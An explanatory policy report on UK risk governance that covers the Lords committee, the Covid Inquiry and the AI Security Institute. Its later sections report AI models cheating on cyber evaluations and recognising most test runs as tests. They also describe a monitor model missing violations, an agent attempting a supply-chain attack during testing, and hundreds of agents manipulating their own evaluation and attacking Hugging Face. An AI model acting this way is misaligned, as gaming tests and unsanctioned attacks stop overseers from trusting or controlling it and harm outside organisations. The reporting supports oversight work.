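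Ministers conceded more on the assessment itself. They agreed to look up to five years ahead where appropriate, update entries continuously, use several scenarios for some risks and assess chronic risks by a separate method. But they kept the two-year limit for malicious risks, because they considered uncertainty beyond two years unacceptably high, and they did not take up the 15-year assessment. They supported sharing as much as possible but did not commit to publishing the Official-Sensitive version, which the committee had asked them to do.

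### Accountable to whom?

The House of Lords (2023) debated the report on 12 January 2023, a few weeks after the government had published its Resilience Framework, a plan for the system up to 2030. Baroness Neville-Rolfe (2023), the Cabinet Office minister, said in *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* that the government was addressing the spirit of the recommendation without a new body. She argued that stronger central teams would make the system more coherent, that the lead department rule already made clear who was responsible for each risk, and that a new sub-committee of the National Security Council would keep ministers involved. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, had asked about a statutory body like the Climate Change Committee. She replied that the existing committee system, presumably Parliament's own, was the most effective way to hold departments to account.

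The committee's experience counts against that reply. Its members needed permission to read the Official-Sensitive assessment and saw it only in the last month of their hearings. According to UK Parliament, the committee ceased to exist when it published its report, so it could not check on progress a year later. Most permanent Commons committees follow one department each, and Pickles had warned that they were unlikely to break down the separation between departments' plans.

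The minister spoke near the end of the debate, so most peers were responding to the written reply and the Framework. Lord Berkeley, a Labour peer, read out the government's sentence about accountability and took it to mean that ministers would carry on as before. Baroness Brinton, a Liberal Democrat, objected that agreement in principle allowed ministers to dilute the recommendations. She wanted a dedicated team that would not be distracted by elections or changes of minister. Lord Clement-Jones, a member of the committee, doubted that the new head of resilience would have any "teeth" when challenging a lead department.

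Browne had a more specific reason to distrust arrangements inside government. Before Covid-19, the government had disbanded the National Security Council's sub-committee on threats and resilience, and it later had to create a replacement. He asked how ministers would prevent the new structures from being disbanded too. This is a strong argument for establishing a risk body by statute, because a prime minister can abolish a Cabinet committee without asking Parliament. It is also an argument against the Office as the committee first described it, because that version would not have been established by an Act.

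Members of the committee disagreed about how far the Framework met their concerns. Lord Robertson, another former defence secretary, thought it had addressed both excessive secrecy and the lack of outside challenge, provided that Parliament made sure ministers acted on it. Arbuthnot, in *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, called it a good start but "shy" about independent challenge, and thought complacency would remain a danger without such challenge. He also found ominous its promise that the Treasury would continue to seek the best value for money, because he wanted the Treasury to change its approach.

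Berkeley pressed the minister again for an independent monitor, and she promised only to reflect on it. His preferred model, the Infrastructure and Projects Authority, published traffic-light ratings of the progress of large government projects. But he conceded that he did not know who in government took notice of them. A new communications network for the emergency services had been on the authority's list for nine years and still did not work. An Office for Preparedness and Resilience could have been ignored in the same way, because it would have had the power to report problems but not to compel anyone to fix them.

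### What ministers built instead

In 2022 the Cabinet Office split the Civil Contingencies Secretariat in two. A new Resilience Directorate took on long-term planning, and a COBR Unit, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms where ministers meet in a crisis, handled the response to emergencies. The committee had complained that responding to crises took up much of the government's time, and planners with their own directorate were less likely to be diverted to emergencies. But both teams remained inside the department that coordinates the system, so neither could audit it independently. The Cabinet Office merged the two into the COBR Directorate in 2025.

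Ministers also appointed a head of resilience, brought more outside experts into the risk assessment, and promised Parliament an annual statement on risks and the government's performance. The government's record in addressing the committee's complaints is mixed.

| Complaint | What changed | Did it meet the complaint? |
|---|---|---|
| Too much secrecy | Ministers promised a more detailed public register, but kept the full assessment classified | Partly |
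| A two-year horizon | Up to five years for some risks, but still two for malicious ones | Partly |
| Neglect of unlikely risks | A separate method for chronic risks, but no 15-year assessment | Only slightly |
| Little outside challenge to the assessment | A review by the Royal Academy of Engineering and more expert advice | Largely, though not independently |
| No audit of departments' plans | Common standards and an annual statement by ministers | No |
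| Little incentive to spend on prevention | General support for investment, but no spending target | No |

The Academy's outside review improved the assessment and contributed to its largest overhaul since officials began producing it in the early 2000s. But the Cabinet Office commissioned the review, and the government called it "semi-independent". The review also examined how officials assess risks, whereas an auditor would check whether departments are prepared for them. For example, engineers can show that officials have underestimated the damage from a power cut without finding out whether the Department for Education has a plan for one.

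The annual statement is a weaker substitute because ministers write it about their own performance, so it is least reliable when they have the most to hide. Lord Harris, who chaired the independent National Preparedness Commission, warned that the statement could become formulaic. He wanted a yearly debate in both Houses and a joint committee to follow the government's progress. Browne's statutory body would have given peers an outside account to compare with the minister's. The government had accepted a yearly debate and said it would welcome scrutiny by any new joint committee, but neither the debate nor the committee would supply the specialist staff to inspect departments' plans.

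Progress was also slow on some changes that ministers had accepted. In March 2022 they said that officials had agreed to include several scenarios for some risks, but in 2026 the Cabinet Office was still promising to consider the idea. An auditor could have questioned the delay in the years between, though that doesn't prove ministers would have moved faster.

### AI and other new technologies

AI was one of the committee's case studies, but none of the 30 recommendations mentions it. Witnesses on AI, including Stephen Cave of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, stressed the value of international work. Biology received more attention. Cassidy Nelson of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute warned that there was no oversight of the industry that carries out dual-use research, which can help people but could also be used to harm them. The committee asked ministers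 to renew the government's neglected Biological Security Strategy, and they agreed.

The committee's most useful finding about emerging technology was that the government had no plans to use the work of a new technology-scanning team in the National Security Risk Assessment. The government was setting up the team under a new Office for Science and Technology Strategy to look for new technologies and assess their capabilities. Ministers replied that the team was among the existing efforts that addressed the committee's concerns, but they did not say that its findings would now go into the assessment.

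The debate took place six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Clement-Jones said he had joined the committee hoping to consider existential risks from technologies such as AI, but had found that the system could not cope even with the medium term. Rees wanted plans for perhaps 20 years ahead, because he expected the danger from engineered pandemics and large cyber attacks to rise every year. When Clement-Jones asked Neville-Rolfe about the five-year limit, she agreed that the main focus was the next five years and offered to discuss it with him later. She classed AI, like climate change, as a chronic risk.

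AI risks fit poorly into this system. If terrorists used AI to design a pathogen, the attack would count as malicious, so officials would look only two years ahead. The wider danger from AI would count as chronic and so get no likelihood score. Under the committee's 15-year assessment, officials would at least have had to explain their reasoning, though perhaps nobody could give a reliable figure for a severe AI emergency ten years from now.

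The Office could also have convened experts on AI without waiting for a department to ask, and checked whether the health and energy departments had planned for attacks that use AI. But the committee, like Ord, proposed no power to demand information from technology companies.

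## The Covid Inquiry's independent body and the 2026 call for a Chief Resilience Officer

In July 2024, eighteen months after ministers turned down the Lords' Office, Baroness Hallett, a retired judge, proposed a similar independent body in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report. The report covered Module 1, on the country's preparedness in the decade before the virus arrived, and she concluded that the governments of the UK had failed their citizens. Ministers declined to create the body. In November 2026 another Lords committee examined the same system and instead called for a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, supported by a Chief Resilience Officer.

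### Prepared for the wrong pandemic

Before 2020, the UK's risk assessment put a pandemic in the top tier of risks, but planners expected influenza. By January 2023, Covid-19 had killed about 211,000 people, more than 2,000 times their upper estimate for a new coronavirus. Officials had had good reason to think the system was sound. Roger Hargreaves told the 2021 Lords committee that other governments regarded the assessment as a "gold standard", a remark repeated in the House of Lords debate of January 2023.

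Much of the UK's poor preparation for Covid-19 came from an assumption about influenza. The government's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, assumed that nobody could stop a new flu virus from spreading and that trying would waste resources. On that assumption, it makes sense to stockpile antiviral drugs and plan for extra deaths, but do little about mass testing, contact tracing or quarantine. The last three proved important against Covid-19, and the UK had to improvise them. Hallett found that the government virtually abandoned its strategy as soon as it faced a real pandemic.

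The government also had evidence that it needed a wider plan. In February 2016 health officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease, and noted that they should compare quarantine with self-isolation. A larger exercise on influenza that October showed that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic. Much of the follow-up work was unfinished when Covid-19 arrived, partly because the government had moved staff to prepare for leaving the EU without a deal.

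Hallett also blamed the quality of advice. Advisers had too little freedom to dissent and faced little outside challenge, so they tended to agree with one another, which she called groupthink. Ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and did not question it enough.

Responsibility was also spread across too many organisations. Baroness Coussins, who chaired the 2026 committee, quotes the Inquiry's description of the planning structures as "labyrinthine in their complexity". The health department led on pandemics, but many committees, agencies, local forums and devolved governments were also involved, and it was hard to tell who should have noticed a gap.

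### The statutory body

Hallett made ten recommendations and called the last one the most important. She wanted the UK government, in consultation with the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, to set up an independent statutory body for whole-system civil emergencies. It would have four duties:

- Give the four governments independent advice on planning and preparedness.
- Assess how well prepared the UK is.
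- Recommend the capacity and capabilities the country needs.
- Consult voluntary organisations and directors of public health about protecting vulnerable people.

Departments would remain responsible for their plans, and ministers for decisions. The independent body would have a narrower role than the Office proposed in 2021, which would have set standards as well as audited against them. It would also be better protected, because an Act of Parliament would establish it. Passing an Act takes time, so Hallett wanted a temporary body operating within 12 months.

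She gave the four governments the duty of reporting to Parliament and the devolved legislatures, with each publishing an account of its preparedness at least every three years. The new body would make those reports more useful, because legislators could compare ministers' accounts with an outside assessor's findings.

### One recommendation closed, another declined

Ministers replied in January 2025. In June, the UK Government's *UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* reported their progress more fully and marked the recommendation for simpler structures as closed.

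That recommendation was for each government to have a single ministerial committee for whole-system emergencies. The prime minister had created one, the National Security Council (Resilience), in July 2024, the month Hallett reported. It oversees work to build resilience over the medium and long term. At the time of the update, its chair was the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, the senior minister in the Cabinet Office. Hallett had wanted the prime minister or deputy prime minister to chair the committee, so ministers closed the recommendation after adopting a slightly weaker version of it.

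The new committee does not affect the case for an independent body, because it consists of the ministers whom such a body would assess. In response to the Inquiry's recommendation for an independent body, the UK Government agreed that it needed more independent scrutiny to reduce the risk of groupthink, but did not think a new statutory body was necessary. Ministers cited the National Audit Office, the Commons Public Accounts Committee and the experts who review the risk assessment. They also promised panels with outside chairs, which the Cabinet Office later piloted.

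These panels could do much of what Hallett wanted. Their members would read plans, interview key officials and examine each whole-system risk in turn. The government would publish their conclusions and what it had done in response, except where information had to stay secret. Ministers expected the work to begin in April 2026.

The panels are still a weaker check than a statutory body, because the Cabinet Office decides whether they meet and could stop them after an embarrassing report. They also take their subjects from the most significant risks in the classified assessment. In 2016 a panel would have carefully reviewed the plans for pandemic influenza, and a good chair might have asked why there was no plan for any other kind of pandemic. But a risk that officials had scored too low, as they did with coronaviruses, might not have had a panel.

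### A minister and an officer for resilience

The House of Lords appointed its National Resilience Committee to examine every aspect of resilience, from national strategy to household supplies. In *Are we ready?*, the committee objected that most plans deal with one emergency at a time, such as a power cut or a cyber attack, when several could happen together or cause one another. The committee considered leadership the main thing missing.

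The House of Lords National Resilience Committee was not convinced that the existing structures could produce the coordination the country needs. It asked for a National Security Council sub-committee on resilience, headed by a Cabinet minister. A Chief Resilience Officer would support the minister and hold the rank of Permanent Secretary, the same as the official who runs a department. Each department would have a Head of Preparedness. The prime minister would give Parliament the annual statement on resilience, which the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster had previously given.

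The sub-committee already existed, so the main changes would be a minister without other duties and a more senior official. The events of summer 2026 show why peers might have wanted them. Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026) records an MP asking where the energy crisis in the strait of Hormuz appeared on the risk register. James Frith, answering for the government on 2 June, promised to come back to her on specifics. Three weeks later, according to Westminster Brief's *National Resilience Planning* (2026), Dame Angela Eagle answered the Commons on coordination between departments. She was the Security Minister and divided her time between the Home Office and the Cabinet Office, while the Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister convened the resilience meetings.

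Former officials and ministers disagreed about how much a new minister would achieve. The National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) from 9 July contains the fullest discussion. Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, told the committee that he had only three powers: he could call a meeting that people had to attend, talk to the Treasury and "mess with their money", or get the prime minister to reprimand a secretary of state. A Chief Resilience Officer would be more senior, but would need the same help from the Treasury and the prime minister.

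McGuinness also pointed out that the country already had a minister for resilience, the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, whose effectiveness depended on authority and attention. He doubted that junior ministers could get departments to act, or that more committees would help. Ed de Minckwitz, a former chief of staff to the deputy prime minister, was more hopeful. He wanted a named minister with enough time for the job and a twice-yearly meeting of resilience ministers that included the Treasury.

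Baroness Neville-Jones, who designed the National Security Council, thought the main issue was "who you put in the jobs rather than the design". She cited Sir Oliver Letwin as a senior minister who had made departments work together. In 2021, Letwin had doubted that any resilience minister could get the money. Both may be right, since getting departments to cooperate is easier than getting the Treasury to pay to prepare for something that may never happen.

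None of the three wanted to abolish lead departments. McGuinness's reason was that departments hold the statutory powers, so anyone at the centre has to work through them. He added that a country with one central command might be able to handle only one emergency at a time. The committee's design fits this advice, because its minister and officer would push departments to act without taking over their work.

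### The minister's objections

A week later, on 16 July, Eagle argued against having a minister responsible only for resilience (National Resilience Committee, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). She said it helped that she also dealt with terrorism and serious crime at the Home Office, because risks are increasingly connected. She told the peers she "would not get too hung up on structures" and rejected a separate national agency too, saying it would have to prepare for every risk without specialist knowledge of any.

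Eagle's point about specialist knowledge is a good argument against an agency that replaces departments, but it is weaker against a Cabinet minister who works through them. A Security Minister's second job covers only some of the connections, since terrorism and crime are relevant to a cyber attack but much less so to a flood or a shortage of medicines. Eagle also said she had been in post for only a month. A full-time minister could be just as new, which is a reason to want a permanent official alongside the minister.

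Hargreaves, who was still operating the system five years after the first Lords inquiry, defended the existing model with more evidence of change. He said the government had shown it was willing to adjust by giving the Cabinet Office joint ownership of the largest risks after Covid-19. He feared that a wholly separate structure would make departments treat resilience as someone else's job. The proposed Heads of Preparedness would partly address this concern because they would work inside the departments.

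### Scrutiny, legislation and the response so far

The committee put much less weight on independent scrutiny than Hallett had. None of the nine key recommendations listed in UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) is for an outside auditor. The closest is for the government to publish its performance against NATO's seven requirements for civil preparedness. This would give the public the same seven headings to check each year, but ministers would still be reporting on their own performance.

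De Minckwitz had warned the peers against letting departments "mark their own homework". He proposed that the Cabinet Office regularly test departments' assumptions, a role that belongs to the second of the three lines of defence. A Chief Resilience Officer would strengthen that second line but not the third.

The committee was more ambitious on legislation. It asked for a statutory duty on companies and public services to run routine stress tests, and for legal status and steady funding for Local Resilience Forums, the groups of emergency services, councils and others that plan for emergencies in each area. It also criticised the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament. Martin (2026) reported in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that the committee thought the bill would set useful minimum requirements but was too narrow.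 One of its members had told Eagle that the bill would not cover attacks like those on Jaguar Land Rover and Marks & Spencer, whereas EU rules extend to manufacturing and food production.

The minister and officer posts would not need a new law, so a prime minister could fill them in a week. A successor could abolish them just as quickly, as the government did with its ministerial committee on threats before Covid-19.

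The government has so far responded only briefly. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told Martin that it would carefully review the report, and that joint action by local, regional and national bodies was "exactly what this government is doing". Governments normally reply to Lords committees within two months, which would mean by mid-January 2027. Ministers are unlikely to accept two of the committee's main requests. Eagle had already argued against a minister solely for resilience. The committee also wants a single national strategy, but when Hallett made a similar request, ministers told her that a single UK-wide document would be unwieldy and would not suit devolution.

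Ten days after the report, the department published the Cabinet Office's *Lead Government Department Expectations Set* (2026), a 79-page document that sets a common baseline for the departments responsible for risks. It partly addresses the complaint about unclear responsibilities. But ministers had promised it by the end of 2025, and the delay of nearly 11 months tends to support the committee's view that nobody was driving the work.

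### What each would have caught before 2020

Hallett's remedy puts a critic outside government, and the committee's puts an owner inside it. They would probably have caught different failures.

| Failure before Covid-19 | Independent statutory body | Minister and Chief Resilience Officer |
|---|---|---|
| Planning only for influenza | Possibly | Unlikely, without outside advice |
| Advisers who agreed too readily | Probably | Unlikely |
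| Departments with no plan for their part in a pandemic | Could report the gap | Could make them write one |
| Unfinished work after exercises | Could publish the delay | Could chase it and seek money |
| Staff moved to no-deal planning | Could object in public | Only if the prime minister agreed |

The first row is the most important and the least certain. An outside body with access to the files would have found the 2016 exercise on MERS, and could have asked why the main strategy ignored it. But experts outside government were mistaken too. The Global Health Security Index, which outside experts compiled, ranked the UK second in the world for readiness in 2019. A statutory body would have recruited from much the same circle of specialists, many of whom also expected influenza. Independence from ministers protects a critic from political pressure, but not from an error the whole profession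 shares. Hallett's body would have needed people with different backgrounds, perhaps from East Asian countries with recent experience of SARS or MERS, or a standing duty to examine scenarios that most experts thought unlikely.

An official responsible for the neglected work inside government would have done better with it. A Chief Resilience Officer who took over in 2017 with a list of lessons from both exercises could have assigned each lesson to a department, set deadlines, and asked the minister to report late departments to the prime minister. This would have produced better plans for social care and schools, and perhaps for quarantine. Those plans might still have been part of a strategy for influenza, because an officer whose job is delivery usually starts from the official list of risks.

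Planning for a no-deal Brexit shows the limit of having a Chief Resilience Officer inside government. The prime minister wanted staff for that work, and the officer would have had to help find them. An independent body could at least have told Parliament what the country was giving up by moving those staff.

Several people have therefore asked for both a risk owner and an independent critic. In Arbuthnot's 2023 debate, Lord Rees wanted a full-time minister at Cabinet level as well as his statutory institute. A witness before another UK Parliament committee, using the example of a novel pathogen, argued that someone with real power outside the department should oversee the people who own the risk, and that independent experts should scrutinise both. That is close to Toby Ord's 2021 structure, in which the critic and the owner each make up for what the other lacks.

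### Would they notice a technology risk?

Both proposals came out of experience with pandemics, floods, power cuts and hostile states. They would help with a disaster caused by new technology once it began to resemble one of these threats. If an AI-assisted attack cut off electricity, hospitals would need the same generators and fuel as after a storm, and either body could check whether they had them.

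Noticing the danger in advance is harder. Hallett's body would assess preparedness for whole-system emergencies, so it could take up AI if its leaders believed that AI could cause one. But it would need staff who understood the technology, and Hallett gave it no specific duty to look for new risks. The expert panels that ministers chose instead are worse placed, because they work through the risks in the classified assessment, and the loss-of-control scenarios for AI are in a separate register. The panels could examine every whole-system risk on their list without considering those scenarios. Planners made a similar mistake with influenza, when they used one detailed scenario to represent a whole class of dangers.

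In 2026 the House of Lords National Resilience Committee recognised the problem in general terms, warning ministers not to treat emerging threats as distant or hypothetical. It wanted them to include such threats in risk assessments, plans and exercises as soon as someone identified them, and to adapt as the threats developed. Its key recommendations also include stronger domestic expertise in emerging technologies. The committee's summary cites the Director of MI5's statement that AI was "supercharging" risks ranging from cyber attacks to biological weapons. The summary thus treats AI as something that makes familiar attacks worse, much as the National Risk Register does, and leaves open who would identify emerging threats.

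At that summer's hearings, McGuinness told peers that new AI tools for finding weaknesses in software, such as Mythos and ChatGPT 5.6, were worrying businesses, partly because many companies could not get access to them and so could not judge the consequences. When a peer asked Eagle a week later about cyber risks made worse by AI, she mostly described ordinary precautions: free guidance, a certificate for basic security, and letters to the heads of large companies. She referred the committee to the AI Security Institute on the models themselves. In this case, the general system could give companies useful advice on basic security, but it depended on a specialist body to know what the newest models could do.

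Two smaller pieces of government work might reduce that dependence. According to the June 2025 update, officials were developing a pilot with the Royal Academy of Engineering to assess the country's capabilities against a broad range of scenarios. Planners using this method could ask whether hospitals could run for a week without computers, and would not first have to predict which virus or AI model might cause the failure.

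The other is the review of the Civil Contingencies Act, which Eagle expected the government to publish in 2027. Hargreaves told the committee that officials were considering whether the state should be able to act when a company makes decisions that are rational for the business but could lead to an emergency. He compared this to environmental law, which restrains companies because their pollution harms other people. He did not mention AI developers, but his description fits a company that releases a dangerous model. Neither Hallett's body nor a Chief Resilience Officer would have the power to stop the release.

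## The AI Security Institute and its move to the Cabinet Office

The UK's standing body for technology risk is the AI Security Institute (AISI), to which the Security Minister referred peers in July 2026. AISI has more than twice as many technical staff as the total posts Toby Ord planned for all extreme risks. Successive governments rejected a general risk body, but AISI has kept its funding under three prime ministers.

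### From taskforce to institute

AISI started in 2023 as a temporary taskforce on frontier AI, chaired by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. That November the government hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) called it the first government-backed organisation of its kind in the world. At the summit, the leading developers also committed to sharing their most powerful models with governments for testing, and AISI still works on that basis.

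By February 2024 the AI Security Institute was testing models before their release, and by May it had more than 30 technical researchers. In late 2024 it published the results of joint tests with its American counterpart on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told a Commons committee that the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which he left to other parts of his department. He set up a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office, and told the institute to test models from any country. He also allowed for the possibility that the models themselves might be dangerous, even without a malicious user.

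The AI Now Institute, an American research group, disliked the change. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* objected to AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, which AI Now took as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence. AI Now argued that security weaknesses in such systems could themselves threaten the country. AISI's work since then has been broader than its new name suggests. It has studied how voters use chatbots, how well AI persuades people and how readily models flatter their users, though nobody at AISI now has the job of looking at bias.

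Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and within days broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had housed AISI from the start. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), science went to the business department and online safety to the culture department. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and the use of AI in public services.

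### Money, staff and powers

Before the move, the AI Security Institute (AISI) put its funding at £66 million a year, eight times the cost of Ord's whole plan. It had over 100 technical staff, more than £15 million to give to outside researchers, and priority use of a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026, the AI minister still put the number of technical experts at "over a hundred" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) mentions another £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI. That money must also pay for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so AISI's share may be modest.

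AISI has no legal powers of its own. No Act of Parliament created it, and in law it is part of a government department. In July 2025 a parliamentarian asked whether ministers would give it statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems at the point of use. Baroness Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, gave much the same answer that October to a question about binding regulatory functions, and described AISI's role as rigorous scientific research.

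AISI therefore gets its access by agreement. It has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, a partnership with Microsoft and what it calls voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI. It cannot demand a model, inspect a company's internal tests, fine anyone or delay a release.

### How a test becomes advice to ministers

If a company has a new model that may be good at hacking, AISI can get access before the public does, provided the company agrees. The testers put the model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, and give it the sort of tools a human hacker would use. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a deliberately weak system and find a hidden piece of text. In a cyber range, a simulated network, it has to carry out a multi-step attack, in which failure at one step can stop the rest.

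The score depends partly on how much computing power the testers allow. AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual limits changed both the measured ability of AI agents and how fast the most advanced AI seemed to be improving. A test that allows too little computing power can therefore make a capable model look harmless. Staff also have to read the record of what the model did, because a model that cheats by finding a shortcut to the answer has not shown that it can hack a real network. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in every one of its cyber evaluations.

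The company can use the results to strengthen its safeguards before release. Inside government, AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the defence laboratory and the Home Office, whose staff know what real attackers are doing and can judge whether a new AI ability matters. AISI then briefs ministers and often publishes a version for the public.

In the spring of 2026, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was significantly better than earlier models at multi-step attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. AISI also shared work with the National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders could use the same abilities. By October, two pilots had used frontier AI to help find and fix over a thousand possible weaknesses in government systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national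 defences against growing AI risks* (2026). AISI's findings were probably one of several reasons for the pilots.

AISI's role is advisory. If a model does badly in a test and the company wants to release it anyway, AISI can warn the company, ministers and the public, but it cannot stop the release.

### What the tests have found

The AI Security Institute's most useful results for planners show how fast AI is improving. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, drew on two years of tests and found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. The length of the cyber tasks that a model can finish on its own was also doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). The strongest models released since then have improved even faster.

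The difference matters to a department that has to score the risk of a malicious attack over the next two years. In that time, task length would grow eightfold if it doubled every eight months, and about 28-fold if it doubled every five. These figures come from what AISI calls a narrow set of cyber tasks, and a model that can finish longer tasks does not make an attack more likely by the same factor. Even so, a department that used last year's trend would badly underestimate what attackers' tools could do by the end of the two years.

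Another study, from July 2026, compared closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. AISI ran both kinds on its cyber evaluations to find which older closed model each open one matched. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. When a closed model shows a dangerous new ability, officials therefore have perhaps half a year before criminals can get a similar model and use it without a company monitoring them.

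In November 2026, AISI described its tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in a letter to the prime minister. These tests are more worrying because they concern the methods people use to keep AI under control. Companies increasingly use one model to check the work of another. According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post about the letter, AISI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this job and it missed 19% of the known violations, or 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning. The reasoning may have contained plausible excuses. Whatever the cause, a company that gave its monitor this reasoning as an extra safeguard could have made its monitoring worse.

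GPT-6.2 Astra also identified 85% of runs as possible tests, although the testers had tried to disguise them. This is a problem for AISI itself, because a model that detects a test may behave better in it than in real use.

AISI also had an accident of its own in 2026, when AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. One of the models, Mythos 5, attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. AISI disclosed the incident, investigated why the model had done it, and tightened the security of its tests, though some of that work was still unfinished in October. AISI was fairly open for a government body, but it investigated itself, and a body that runs dangerous experiments would normally have somebody outside it to check its safety.

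### The team for AI's other risks

In February 2024 ministers announced another unit, which attracted much less attention. DSIT was recruiting a multidisciplinary team to assess and monitor existing and emerging AI risks across every sector. The team belonged to a new central function meant to help regulators take a consistent approach. Ministers also planned a steering committee of officials and regulators, and a cross-economy register of AI risks, on which they would consult experts.

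On paper, this team was closer to a general risk body than AISI was. AISI tests models for a few severe dangers, whereas the cross-sector team could have compared those dangers with discrimination, fraud or the failure of an AI system in a hospital. It could also have noticed a risk that fell between two regulators' remits.

The register lasted at least two years, since Dan Jarvis cited it in February 2026 when a parliamentarian asked about loss of control. Five months later, DSIT, the department responsible for it, no longer existed. The Cabinet Office's fact sheet on the changes lists where AISI and AI strategy moved, but has no entry for the risk team or its register. They most likely followed AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, but they may have gone to the business department, which took on AI preparedness according to *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball,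 2026). The announcement did not make anyone responsible for the register, which was the government's main list of AI risks outside the national assessment.

### The Taskforce and the October measures

Burnham put AISI in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which also contains No 10 and the core of the Cabinet Office. AISI sits alongside an AI Taskforce, which has a much more commercial purpose. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) gives the Taskforce the job of transforming public services and promoting growth, on the model of the taskforce that bought Covid-19 vaccines. The AI Taskforce's chair is Lord Vallance, the former chief scientific adviser who gave evidence to the 2021 Lords committee.

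| Person or body | Main job | Answers to |
|---|---|---|
| AI Taskforce | Carry out the AI strategy, raise growth, spread AI through public services | Cabinet Secretary and AI minister |
| Lord Vallance | Chair the Taskforce | Prime minister |
| Kanishka Narayan, AI minister | Lead the Taskforce and attend Cabinet | Prime minister |
| AISI | Test models, research safeguards, advise government | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet |
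| AI Cabinet Committee, from November 2026 | Bring ministers together on AI's opportunities and risks | Prime minister, as its chair |

Narayan attends Cabinet but is not a full member. Ball questioned how much of AI policy Narayan would oversee day to day, because the business and culture departments were also responsible for parts of it.

On 12 October Narayan announced measures on AI risk. The government would examine how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, possibly through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The National Cyber Security Centre and AISI would work out how to respond to an incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Ministers would also look at protecting hospitals and utilities from AI systems that escape human oversight. The National Risk Register has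 no scenario for an emergency of this kind.

Near misses are worth collecting because officials have few severe AI accidents to learn from. In one that July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated to manipulate their own evaluation. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face reported the break-in. A reporting duty on developers would have required OpenAI to tell officials about the incident, but it would not have helped OpenAI notice it sooner.

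It isn't clear that the new measures would create such a duty. Ministers promised to work out the details with parliamentarians, experts and the operators who would have to carry out the measures. "Operators" suggests hospitals and power companies more than AI laboratories. A water company that reports damage to its systems by an AI agent can't also report what the model did in the laboratory six months earlier.

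### The letter of 29 November

The most prominent advice from the AI Security Institute (AISI) so far is a four-page letter to Burnham about AI companies using AI to build AI. AISI's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, distinguishes AI research automation from recursive self-improvement. In AI research automation, AI systems write code, run experiments and test some of their own ideas, while people still set the priorities. In recursive self-improvement, AI develops its successors without human intervention. AISI is uncertain how far or how fast companies will move from the first to the second, and sees reasons why progress could slow down as well as speed up.

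Companies are already well into the first stage. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Each OpenAI researcher now directs almost six eight-hour days of AI work for each day of their own, up from half a day at the start of the year. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated from the companies' internal data that this use of AI had roughly doubled how fast models were improving.

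Human checking has not grown to match. About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor had flagged roughly 100,000 records of their activity, and people looked at about 50, or one in 2,000.

Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, and Nate Burnikell, its director of research, concluded in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that AI could improve faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They described themselves as "highly uncertain" about this. They were firmer about safety techniques and, according to Self (2026) in *Burnham*, saw no reliable evidence that current ones would be adequate for much more capable systems. They added that clear proof of a sharp acceleration might arrive only "once it is already under way".

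AISI built its reputation on testing models shortly before release. If companies use their best models internally for months to develop the next ones, ministers who rely on those tests will learn too late that AI development is accelerating. An assessor would need continuing information from inside the companies about how much research AI is doing, how fast results are improving and how often the monitors miss something.

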